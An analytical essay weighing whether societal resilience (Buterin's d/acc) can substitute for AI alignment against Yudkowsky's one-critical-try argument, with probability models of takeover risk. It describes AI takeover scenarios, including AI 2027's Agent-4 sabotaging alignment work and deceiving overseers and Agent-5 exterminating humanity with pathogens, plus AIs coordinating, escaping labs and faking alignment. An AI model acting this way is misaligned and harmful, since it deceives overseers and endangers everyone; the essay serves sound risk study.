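# Can Societal Resilience Stand In for AI Alignment? Defensive Acceleration and the One-Critical-Try Argument

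## What defensive accelerationists and one-critical-try pessimists claim

AI alignment is the work of giving an AI system aims and behavior that do not turn it against the people it serves. In debates about AI, resilience is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm caused by AI or by people using it, whatever the AI's aims. Examples include vaccine factories, patched software and good ventilation. Much of their appeal is that they work even if nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network.

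Two camps disagree about how much resilience can make up for poor alignment. Defensive accelerationists want to speed up technologies that protect people while keeping power spread out, a program they call d/acc. Their best-known spokesman is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The pessimists, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold that humanity gets one critical try, meaning a first situation in which nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards. Both camps are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.

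### Misuse, takeover and handover

"AI risk" covers at least three dangers, and resilience does not help equally against all of them.

In misuse, a person directs an AI to do harm. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) describes several cases. Somebody designs a plague and has a laboratory synthesize the sequence and ship it within five days. A ruling group of five hundred people, or of five, uses AI to watch and police an entire country. A dictator sends robots over a border where human soldiers might have refused to go. An AI that faithfully serves its user does not prevent any of these harms, and the dictator can use it as a weapon.

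In a takeover attempt, one or more AIs try to seize control from humans on their own behalf. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an AI's final goal, it can usually pursue that goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Humans hold resources it could use and are able to switch it off. Buterin thinks this argument is worth worrying about. He writes that a superintelligent AI that turned on people might leave no survivors, perhaps not even on Mars.

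Humans can hand control to AIs without any hostile act. People let AIs make more and more decisions because AIs decide better, and any country or firm that insists on human judgment falls behind those that don't. For this reason, Buterin finds the human captains of *Star Trek* implausible except as a temporary stage, and he expects humans to drift toward the position of pets. He suggests that an AI under human control would be like an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old, who could probably talk the child into signing a release.

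Filters, vaccines and secure code work against attacks, so they are relevant to misuse and takeover attempts. They do little about handover, in which people give AIs control without any attack. The two camps argue mostly about takeover, but handover affects that argument too, because people who have let AIs run their networks, hospitals and police may have given away their means of defense before an attack begins.

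### Buterin's program

Buterin published the 2023 essay a month after the investor Marc Andreessen put out a manifesto for technology and markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he objects that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit alone will not pick the right direction. His evidence is mostly environmental. Smog, acid rain and the thinning ozone layer all got better, he says, because people organized to fix them; one version of a civilization's technology causes a problem and the next version solves it. But in each of those cases, people survived years of damage and were able to repair it. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would leave no one alive to do that.

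The "d" in "d/acc" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential", which comes from an older idea in effective altruism that protective technologies should be developed ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin's emphasis is political. He argues that small communities can govern themselves where defense is easy, but people end up under whoever offers protection where attack is easy. He credits Switzerland's mountains with a good part of its freedom. In nine small social media polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed for ten years or monopolized by a company, a government or an international body, and delay won every time.

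He sorts defense into four fields:

- Physical defense includes missile shields, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, since he expects such breakdowns to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defense means cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from open designs.
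- Cyber defense means security chips, isolated browser applications and cryptographic proofs. It covers the cases in which reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is.
- Informational defense covers the murkier cases, such as rumors and scams. His favorite tool is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which surfaces the notes that users across the political spectrum approve.

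In 2023 he said that none of this was his answer to superintelligence, a problem the four fields had not addressed. He doubted that many rival AIs could hold one another in check, because an AI that improves itself may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are stronger than people, no outside force can restore the balance. He also did not think that people working with hand-held tools could compete with a mind a thousand times faster. He proposed a gradual merger of humans with machines, starting with brain-computer interfaces.

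By January 2025, when Buterin published *d/acc* (2025), defense had become more central to his argument. The criticism he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics said that half a century would be enough time to build defensive technologies, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin agreed enough to support legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He called both stopgaps because whatever runs on a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

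A stopgap has to buy time for something, so he asked how an AI would take over the world. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people either to trust it or to distrust each other. He matched these threats with cyber, biological and informational defense. This turned the 2023 list into a list of obstacles to a takeover attempt, which is the version of d/acc that conflicts with Yudkowsky's view.

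### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) allows that people can learn a great deal from the failures of weak AI systems, as engineers ordinarily do. But it argues that at some level of ability, an unaligned system would kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the failure. Alignment methods would therefore have to work the first time anyone runs a system at that level, although people could only test them below it. Yudkowsky expects many problems to stay hidden until then, such as an AI behaving well to fool its programmers. He also argues that waiting would not remove the difficulty, because he guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

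Resilience plays little part in Yudkowsky's argument because he thinks a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary channel to the outside world would soon stop depending on human infrastructure. In his illustration, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, bribes or persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and so obtains a microscopic factory whose products spread through the atmosphere and kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The scenario rests on theoretical analysis of nanotechnology that nobody has built, so a reader who doubts that step has reason to doubt the speed and completeness of the killing as well. Yudkowsky also expects no rescue from rival AIs, because he thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

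He sets a modest standard for alignment. He would accept a powerful AI that carried a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty. He also thinks the problem can be solved, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He writes that if there are any survivors, alignment has succeeded, by whatever method. Taken literally, that would make a good enough vaccine a form of alignment, which is a reason to keep the terms "alignment" and "resilience" separate.

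Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in a 2025 book whose title is its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two camps do talk to each other. Buterin thanks Soares, among others, for comments on the 2023 essay.

### The argument over AI 2027

The most direct exchange between the two views concerned AI 2027, a forecast written as a story with two endings. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several others published it in April 2025. Buterin responded to the bleaker "race" ending.

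In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each better than any human at AI research and about fifty times faster. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, cannot distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 develops its own goals. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging alignment work, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

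In much of what follows, humans hand control to AI. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and gains their trust. By December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but it waits because humans might still manage to shut it down. By mid-2028 it is transforming the economy, and a robot build-up follows. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, the AI then in control, releases a dozen quiet-spreading pathogens in major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

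Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument and asks whether its last step, the extermination of humanity, would work. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and acknowledges a very important debate over whether it is dangerous by default, but he argues neither point. He objects that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though the world has supposedly cured cancer and learned to upload minds by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. A clean extermination then looks unlikely, although he still expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous, and he calls his own arguments speculative.

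His argument also does not require the humans to win, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might be deterred by a high probability that its attack would partly fail. He says the defenses will hold only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack everybody's defenses at once, and it does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

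The deterrence argument partly fits the story. Agent-5 does hold back in 2027 for fear of losing, but it uses the time to make sure that it cannot lose. Deterrence gives the humans about two and a half years, which they waste. The complaint about one-sided progress seems to me only half right as a reading of the scenario. Everyone's powers grow enormously, but Agent-5 supplies them by advising the officials and designing the software and smaller AIs that people buy. More sensors help only if somebody other than the attacker makes them. Kokotajlo made a related point in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. Buterin wants individuals to have a locally running AI that is loyal to them, and Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make one.

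### A strong claim and a weak one

Buterin and Yudkowsky agree on more than their dispute suggests. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin writes that slowing superintelligence is still good, that ten years would be safer than three, and that alignment work is still good unless it ends up making AI more capable. Yudkowsky grants that experiments on weaker systems teach something, and says that a century of unlimited retries would be enough to solve alignment.

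Few people defend the strong claim that resilience can replace alignment, and Buterin is not one of them. He opposes staking everything on a single well-aligned AI that wins the race and then rules, because if it later goes wrong, nobody has any countermeasures left.

The dispute is over the weak claim, which concerns the reliability bar. This is the highest probability of misalignment that people can accept while keeping total risk under some limit. If defenses defeated half of all takeover attempts, the acceptable probability would roughly double. Buterin thinks something like this is possible because he believes people can adjust the leading AI's power to finish off humanity. Yudkowsky believes they no longer can once an AI is capable enough, because such an AI needs nothing that the defenders control.

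Even where better defenses raise the risk of misalignment that people can tolerate, the looser standard helps only those whose alignment methods come close to meeting it. Someone who would accept a 1 percent chance of misalignment without good defenses, and 2 percent with them, gains nothing if the actual chance is 90 percent. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is close to 100 percent with present techniques.

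## Deciding what counts as the one critical try

Better defenses raise the tolerable risk of misalignment only if they would hold against failures that society could not otherwise correct. Neither camp in this debate denies that society can survive an AI that gives bad legal advice or deletes a company's database. They disagree about where uncorrectable failures begin and whether good defenses could keep them from becoming possible.

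### Two space probes and a line of forts

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky tried to clarify what he means by a single try. He was evidently frustrated that, as he sees it, people who work on AI safety keep misreading him as claiming that weaker AIs can teach us nothing and that a superintelligence would win instantly. In his view, having only one try itself makes the project harder. He counts this among several "curses" in the spirit of Murphy's Law and illustrates it with three projects that failed despite a lot of preparation.

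NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. The engineers had foreseen problems like this and had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to keep the battery from draining too far, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. The ground team tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

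A more careful check on Earth could probably have caught this mistake, so the case is weak evidence that single-try projects are bound to fail. It does illustrate the limits of remote repair. The radio link let engineers fix the lander from Earth, but the lander was still out of reach, so once the link itself failed, they could do nothing. Yudkowsky compares the link to the wings of an airplane, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless. Much of what people count as resilience, such as software patches, monitoring and emergency shutdowns, consists of similar repair channels. These can fail by accident, as Viking's did, and a hostile AI would also have a reason to disable them.

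The Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well. It could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Yudkowsky grants that all this knowledge is why the mission came so close to working. He adds that AI developers understand the insides of their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. (How much tests on weaker AIs can teach about stronger ones is a dispute of its own.)

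The last example is a defense, which makes it the most relevant to resilience. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts, but left gaps where the terrain seemed to offer enough protection. The French command expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. Some war games had suggested that the Germans might get through in time, but the command set the results aside. In May 1940 the Germans organized their passage through the forest carefully, used their own aircraft to keep French aircraft away, and got through in time. France fell and had no second chance to fortify the Ardennes.

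Several readers objected that this is the popular version of the story. The French meant the forts to push any attack into the Low Countries, where their field army would meet it. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2021), describes this as an old use of fortresses. Some European states built them to delay an offensive until their own armies were ready, and before both world wars France built them to close off certain lines of attack. On this reading, the Maginot Line did its job and the French army then lost the battle.

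The correction does little harm to Yudkowsky's point, since the command still misjudged the Ardennes and got no second attempt. It also makes the example a better match for resilience. The forts gave an army time and a favorable place to fight, but nobody expected them to win the war alone. Air filters and vaccine factories could similarly give people time, but people would still have to use that time to defeat a superintelligence.

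### Are the defenses part of the try?

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who rejects the idea that France has only one chance. The official points out that the country will not collapse when one soldier falls, that the Germans cannot all teleport into Paris, and that Russia might be persuaded to attack Germany from the other side. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, because the official concludes that a war is recoverable from the fact that many parts of it are. Similarly, a shoemaker can redesign a shoe many times, but most founders get only one attempt at making a particular shoe company succeed.

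Pointing out that the invasion was gradual does not help the official's argument either. German battalions crossed the border one after another, in a continuous process, and France still had no time to study the first battalion and rebuild the forts before the next arrived. One reader replied that an AI takeover might unfold slowly enough for people to step in halfway, for instance by banning the training of large new models. That is possible, but it is a claim about speed and does not refute Yudkowsky's point, because a slow disaster is still final if people respond more slowly than it grows.

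He applies the same reasoning to people who expect several superintelligences to police one another. If that arrangement fails, everyone dies, so he counts it as part of the single try. Similarly, the filters, patched software, locally controlled police and loyal AI in every household that Buterin proposes would together make up one attempt, as the forts, army reforms and war plans did for France.

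This is right as a way of counting tries, but the count doesn't determine the odds. Suppose an attacker has to get through five defenses and has an even chance against each. If the defenses are independent, the attacker gets through all five about 3 percent of the time. That is still a single try, but most people would much rather face it than a try with only one defense. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a clever attacker will look for one weakness that gets past several defenses.

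Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept that humanity gets a single critical try and dispute only the odds of surviving it. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, agreed that there will be critical tries. He thinks that each level of AI ability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that the chance depends heavily on what people did beforehand with weaker AIs, including "hardening the world". He said Yudkowsky's post did not change his estimate of how useful such preparation is. Kokotajlo mostly sides with Yudkowsky and tentatively gives an 80 or 90 percent chance that the leading companies lose control of their AIs if they race ahead on current plans. But he also thinks that layers of redundancy and monitoring, and incentives for AIs to cooperate, could make a critical try survivable.

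Resilience can affect whether a given try is critical. If the defenses would defeat a rogue AI, people could recover from running it. The critical try then comes later, with the first AI that could beat the defenses. This fits Yudkowsky's wording, since he speaks of the moment when there is enough superintelligence around to kill humanity if it tried.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already made explicit in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that what counts as the critical try depends on the state of the world. He ties it to the first point, if one ever comes, at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that point, people are safe because a takeover attempt would fail, but afterward they are safe only as long as the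 AIs choose not to attempt one.

The advantage comes in degrees. Each new AI may have a somewhat better chance of success than the last, and people may not know when the chance has become serious. The advantage also need not belong to one AI, and Carlsmith distinguishes four cases.

In the usual scenario, a single AI agent could take over without help from other AIs. Carlsmith counts copies of the same system as one agent if they are all working toward the same result. By that standard, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027 are one agent. He thinks people should try to ensure that no AI agent is ever able to take over alone, by keeping power (including power from AI) widely distributed and by continually improving defensive technology. This plan is very close to d/acc. It would be hard to carry out if one AI started far ahead of everyone else or improved itself very fast.

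**Several AIs coordinating.** Suppose the only way to stop a powerful agent A is to use agents B, C and D, because only a superintelligent defender can keep out a superintelligent hacker. Then the four together may be able to take over even though none could alone. Carlsmith finds this hard to avoid but lists some ways around it. AI systems that don't act as agents, or tools whose workings humans can verify, could do part of the defending. People could also deny the AIs any private channel in which to plot, though he doubts this would work against highly superintelligent ones.

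Among humans today, no individual could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but some large groups perhaps could if all their members cooperated. Most people do not worry much about this. Carlsmith asks how much of that comfort depends on the values of the people in those groups, how much depends on other factors, and whether those other factors would also apply to AIs.

**Many AIs might try to seize power at about the same time without coordinating.** A war or natural disaster could make seizing power newly attractive to many of them. One AI's open attempt could have the same effect, because others might want a share of the gains or fear the crackdown. AIs that share a flaw because developers built them in similar ways would be especially likely to act at the same time. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to avoid than a coordinated takeover, because cutting the AIs off from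 one another does not prevent it.

**Many AIs over a long period.** Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country. Agent B, with no knowledge of A, does something similar in another country. If the escapes are a few days apart, people may have to fight both at once, but if they are six months apart, people may have recovered fully from the first before the second begins.

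Carlsmith's remarks on avoiding each kind carry over to resilience as follows.

| Who has the advantage | What resilience could prevent | What resilience could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | The advantage itself, if networks, public health, armed forces and other AIs stay strong relative to any single agent | A jump in one AI's ability that outruns every defense before anyone can improve them |
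| Several AIs coordinating | Part of the advantage, where people can check the defenses themselves or can watch how the AIs communicate | A plot that includes the AIs running the defenses |
| Many AIs at about the same time | A local shock turning into a general collapse, if people can still run essential services without AI | The same flaw surfacing in most of the AIs that society runs on, within days |
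| Many AIs over a long period | A gradual loss of control, if people notice and contain each escape before the next | Losses that nobody notices, or that people do not want to reverse |

The table suggests that the distinction within d/acc between defenses that rely on AI and those that don't matters more than Buterin's four fields. Clean air and local vaccine production work the same way whether or not AIs are conspiring. An AI that patches software is excellent protection against a lone attacker, but it could also join a conspiracy. Defenders who rely mostly on AI guards therefore reduce the risk of a lone takeover but raise the risk of a joint one. The size of that second risk depends on why AIs might coordinate, and so on whether the guards can be trusted.

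One reader of Carlsmith's post thought that the most likely near-term failure would begin with handover, and that a decisive advantage would come only afterwards. This danger is the reason for the last entry in the table.

### Takeover as a single try for the AI

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if a war is a single try for France, it is also a single try for Germany. One noted that the German plan for getting past the Maginot Line also had to work the first time, and it did. Winning a war only requires making fewer mistakes than your opponent, so it is not especially hard in the way that landing on Mars is. Another reader asked whether the first AI takeover attempt would probably fail for the same reasons Yudkowsky expects the first superintelligence to go wrong.

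Probability gives this some support. The weaker side has a better chance of winning a single game than a series. A player who wins 70 percent of individual games wins about 84 percent of best-of-five matches. If the AI is the stronger player, humans should prefer to play once. Also, in AI 2027, Agent-4 cannot go back and hide its sabotage better once researchers have found signs of it.

An obvious answer is that the gap in ability may be too large for it to matter that the AI gets only one try, just as nobody worries about having only one game of chess against a baby. The reader who had asked the question replied that chess is a poor comparison, because a computer can check every position, whereas human society is full of feedback that nobody understands well. The first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people respond to one. That seems a fair point about an AI somewhat more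 capable than people, but it is much less reassuring if the AI is far more capable.

The AI may also get more tries than people do. If it releases a pathogen that fizzles out and nobody traces it, the AI has lost almost nothing and can try something else. If people do trace it, copies of the AI may already be running where nobody can reach them. One reader guessed, without giving a derivation, that an AI would get between ten and a thousand attempts. The number matters because even with a 5 percent chance of success each time, twenty independent attempts succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that people learn nothing between attempts. Resilience measures such as early detection of outbreaks and good logging of computer systems would let people notice failed attempts and learn from them.

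A failed takeover can also be fatal to humans. An AI might release a virus that kills everyone and then find that it cannot keep its own power stations running. The deterrence Buterin hopes for would prevent this only if the AI judged its own chances well. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to the 2025 book, suggests that an AI might still gamble on a 10 percent chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to come later and this looks like its best opportunity. People would probably survive that attempt and get a warning from it, but they would still have to deal with a later AI whose chance was 95 percent.

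The objection therefore helps the defenders most against AIs that are only moderately stronger than people. Resilience could lower such AIs' odds of takeover enough that they hesitate or fail in public.

### Asteroids and time limits

Another reader asked whether any extinction threat is not a single try. If the phrase means only that extinction is permanent, it adds nothing to the word "extinction". He gave the example of a giant asteroid arriving very soon, which Yudkowsky said was a single try.

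A reader gave a better answer, defining a critical try as one where the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. By this definition, an asteroid usually just sets a time limit. People can send a mission to deflect it, watch what happens, and send another if there is time. Depending on the warning they get, they may have time for five missions, one, or none. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because however early people finish it, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid hits it. Launching a superintelligence is also a critical try, because the superintelligence could stop anyone from launching a corrected version.

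Ten independent teams trying to deflect an asteroid give humanity ten chances, since only one has to succeed. That isn't true of ten companies racing to build a superintelligence, because the fastest one decides the outcome.

Resilience involves both kinds of problem. Building defenses is mostly work against a time limit. Engineers can install air filters, see how they perform in a flu season and install better ones, and ordinary criminals expose software companies' mistakes every week. Defenders can keep improving this way until an AI exists that could overcome their defenses. Running that AI is the critical try. Defenses that nobody can test until a superintelligence attacks are like the shield near Earth, and defenders should rely on them as little as possible.

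### When a single try is harmless

Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a newly opened bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether it contains deadly poison. He uses the example to show that finality alone is no reason to worry, since the bottle is almost certainly fine. He also describes a small science experiment near a supervolcano. If it somehow set off an eruption that caused human extinction, nobody would learn from the mistake, yet running it may be perfectly reasonable. People also get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, usually by working up to them in safer conditions that are similar enough.

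So the pessimists need to show that failure is likely as well as final. In *The Problem*, MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not soon respond aggressively. The three examples in Yudkowsky's post show that capable people fail at such projects fairly often, but they were chosen because they failed, and they do not establish a figure like that. In the discussion of his post, a former aerospace engineer offered a rougher but more useful comparison. About half of the early cubesats (very small, cheap satellites, many built by universities) either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent. He credits much of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to off-the-shelf components that had flown before, which in effect gave builders retries on other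 people's missions.

AI developers do not get quite that benefit. Kokotajlo notes that a new model usually differs from the previous one in many ways, because developers test a batch of improvements separately and then combine them. He also argues that the critical try is likely to come more than once, since each generation of AI helps to build the next and any generation could go wrong. If two tries each carry a one-in-three chance of disaster and are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is five in nine. Over many generations, the risk per generation has to shrink quickly to keep the total risk low. With a constant 10 percent risk per generation, the chance of avoiding disaster for twenty generations is about 12 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each time, that chance stays above 80 percent for any number of generations.

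The odds may also be better than they look. Carlsmith points out that people may think disaster is likely because they don't know some fact that no amount of skill would change. For example, AI systems trained in the usual way may not end up pretending to be aligned in order to gain power, in which case people would succeed without having solved the problem. The danger depends on the kind of misalignment too. As one reader of Yudkowsky's post noted, a system that cheats on its tasks to earn a reward is misaligned, but it need not threaten everybody's life as a power-seeking system would.

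### The premise each side needs

Yudkowsky's argument requires the premise that some AI or group of AIs will reach a decisive strategic advantage, but it does not require a sudden leap or a lone AI. The online material for his book with Soares, quoted in the comments on the same non-review, distinguishes the time before "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences" could kill people if they preferred to from the time after, and says that alignment achieved before must carry over to the conditions after. In the later period, resilience is by definition no longer enough, and people's survival depends on what the AIs want.

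The defenders need the premise that people can avoid that point or postpone it. Avoiding it is demanding, because it means avoiding all four kinds of advantage for as long as anybody keeps building stronger AIs. Carlsmith, like Buterin, wants to prevent any single AI from being able to take over, but he thinks some set of AIs will probably be able to do so together eventually if development continues unabated. He adds that anyone who deploys an AI because they believe it could not do harm even if it tried is making a critical try on that claim. A society that trusts its defenses likewise has to be right about how strong they are.

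Postponing the critical try is a more modest goal. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that a three-year period with near-human AIs, before they became obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence and that it might be better to work toward a pause. Yudkowsky describes one way the series of critical tries could end. He would count it as a victory to have what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", provided those AIs could stabilize the world and were smart enough to notice if they could not align their successors. He suspects that such AIs would fall short. Still, this gives defenders a more definite task than holding out forever, because their defenses would have to last from the first AI that might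 attempt a takeover until the first one that people could trust to build the next.

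## Calculating how far resilience could lower the reliability bar

Suppose that ten generations of AI separate the first system that might attempt a takeover from the first that people could trust to build its successors. A simple calculation can show how much defenses would help over that period. The calculation is original to this report, and its inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

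Let p be the chance that a generation of AI attempts a takeover, r the chance that society survives an attempt, n the number of generations, and R the total risk that people are willing to accept. Each generation ends in disaster with probability p(1 − r). If the generations are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^n, which for small risks is close to n × p(1 − r). To keep the total under R, p can be at most about R / (n(1 − r)).

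If R is 1 percent and n is 10, a society without defenses can accept a p of 0.1 percent. If it would survive nine attempts out of ten, it can accept a p of 1 percent, which loosens the standard for alignment by a factor of ten. Mediocre defenses help much less. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 only doubles the acceptable p, while raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten again.

"Surviving" has to mean that people keep enough control to correct what went wrong. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* argues that a plague would probably leave many people alive, but that alone does not make r high. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo accepted that countermeasures could stop a single strike from winning everything, but not that they would stop the AI from winning the war. In his example, France would need a power grid that resists superintelligent hackers, and would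 also have to beat an army of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories.

The attacker also chooses the method of attack. Suppose society would survive a cyberattack with probability 0.95, a plague with probability 0.9 and a campaign of persuasion with probability 0.5. An AI that knows this will use persuasion, so r is 0.5, and better vaccines do not change it. If the AI can try all three and the outcomes are independent, r falls to about 0.43.

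The limit R matters as much as the defenses. With R at 50 percent, roughly the standard Yudkowsky says he would accept, the exact formula allows p to be about 7 percent without defenses and 67 percent if r stays at 0.9. Anyone who believed in defenses that good could accept AIs that usually attempt a takeover, if they were also willing to live through the attempts. Yudkowsky, however, expects r to be close to zero once AI is capable enough.

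### When defenses fail or a flaw persists

How quickly r would fall depends largely on how fast AI advances compared with how long defenses take. Suppose that r is 0.9 for nine generations and zero for the tenth. The total risk is then p × (9 × 0.1 + 1), or 1.9p, so p can be at most about 0.53 percent. Even with perfect defenses in the first nine generations, p could not exceed 1 percent, because the tenth would use up the whole allowance. A steady decline is worse. If r falls in equal steps from 0.9 in the first generation to zero in the tenth, p can be at most about 0.18 percent, less than twice what an undefended society could accept.

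Developers don't have to hold every generation to the same standard. In the late-collapse case, they could let p be 0.5 percent for each of the first nine generations, which adds 0.45 percentage points to total risk, and hold the tenth to 0.55 percent. Resilience can make up for some carelessness with early systems, but not with an AI that the defenses would not stop.

So far, the model has treated each generation's risk as independent, but developers may carry the same flaw from one model to the next. Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion of Buterin's essay that even hundreds of leading companies would be training AI with similar methods and data. Suppose a single flaw is present with probability p and causes a takeover attempt in every generation. If r is 0.9, society has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten attempts, so the flaw, if present, leads to disaster 65 percent of the time.

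The table gives the highest acceptable p under each assumption, for ten generations and a total risk of 1 percent.

| How attempts arise | No defenses | r = 0.9 throughout | r = 0.9 for nine generations, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent risk in each generation | 0.1% | 1% | 0.53% |
| One flaw that nobody ever repairs | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| One flaw, with an even chance of repair after each survived attempt | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
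| One flaw that people repair after the first survived attempt | 1% | 10% | 10% |

A persistent flaw is less dangerous to an undefended society, which faces the risk once instead of ten times, but it removes most of the benefit of defenses. Without any repair, r would have to be about 0.99 in every generation to restore the tenfold gain. If the defenses are useless against the last generation, they only gain time, which is roughly what the pessimists expect.

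Repair makes the biggest difference. If people fix the flaw after the first attempt, it no longer matters that their defenses would have failed against the tenth generation. But training that only teaches the AIs to hide the flaw until they are stronger puts society back in the second row, with fewer warnings. The model cannot predict whether survived attempts would lead to real repairs, because that depends on how companies and governments behave.

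Shared weaknesses also matter within a single generation, where several safeguards must all fail before an AI can cause a disaster. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques have many failure modes in common.

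They suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same holds for defenses. Two defenses that each work 90 percent of the time but always fail together give an r of 0.9. Adding an independent third defense that works only half the time raises r to 0.95, which doubles the acceptable p.

### Published models of the same question

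Other people have calculated the risk by multiplying probabilities, usually without separate generations. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AIs might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any that do have a reason to (oversight). Disaster requires all four to fail.

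In one of their illustrative examples, the barriers have a 10 percent chance of saving humanity, a ban 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent, each assuming the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. Raising oversight to 90 percent would cut this to 3.6 percent. With oversight at 90 percent, the chance of destruction would be only 7.2 percent even if alignment were certain to fail.

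A 90 percent chance of successful oversight is a much bigger claim than an r of 0.9, so this is weaker support than it looks for the view that defenses can stand in for alignment. Oversight, as the paper defines it, must work against every misaligned system for thousands of years. A defense that defeats nine attempts out of ten defeats ten in a row only 35 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 40 percent in the paper's example. This is the paper's reason for skepticism about oversight, since safety measures depend on fallible people and machines, and small risks accumulate. The paper's definition of oversight is also narrower than resilience because it does not include vaccines or air filters.

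Leonard Dung objected that their method gives only an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out other ways to survive, such as aligned AIs holding misaligned ones in check. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They also compared a world with one superintelligence to a world with many. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about 30 percent will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about 30 percent of the resources and humanity survives with that share.

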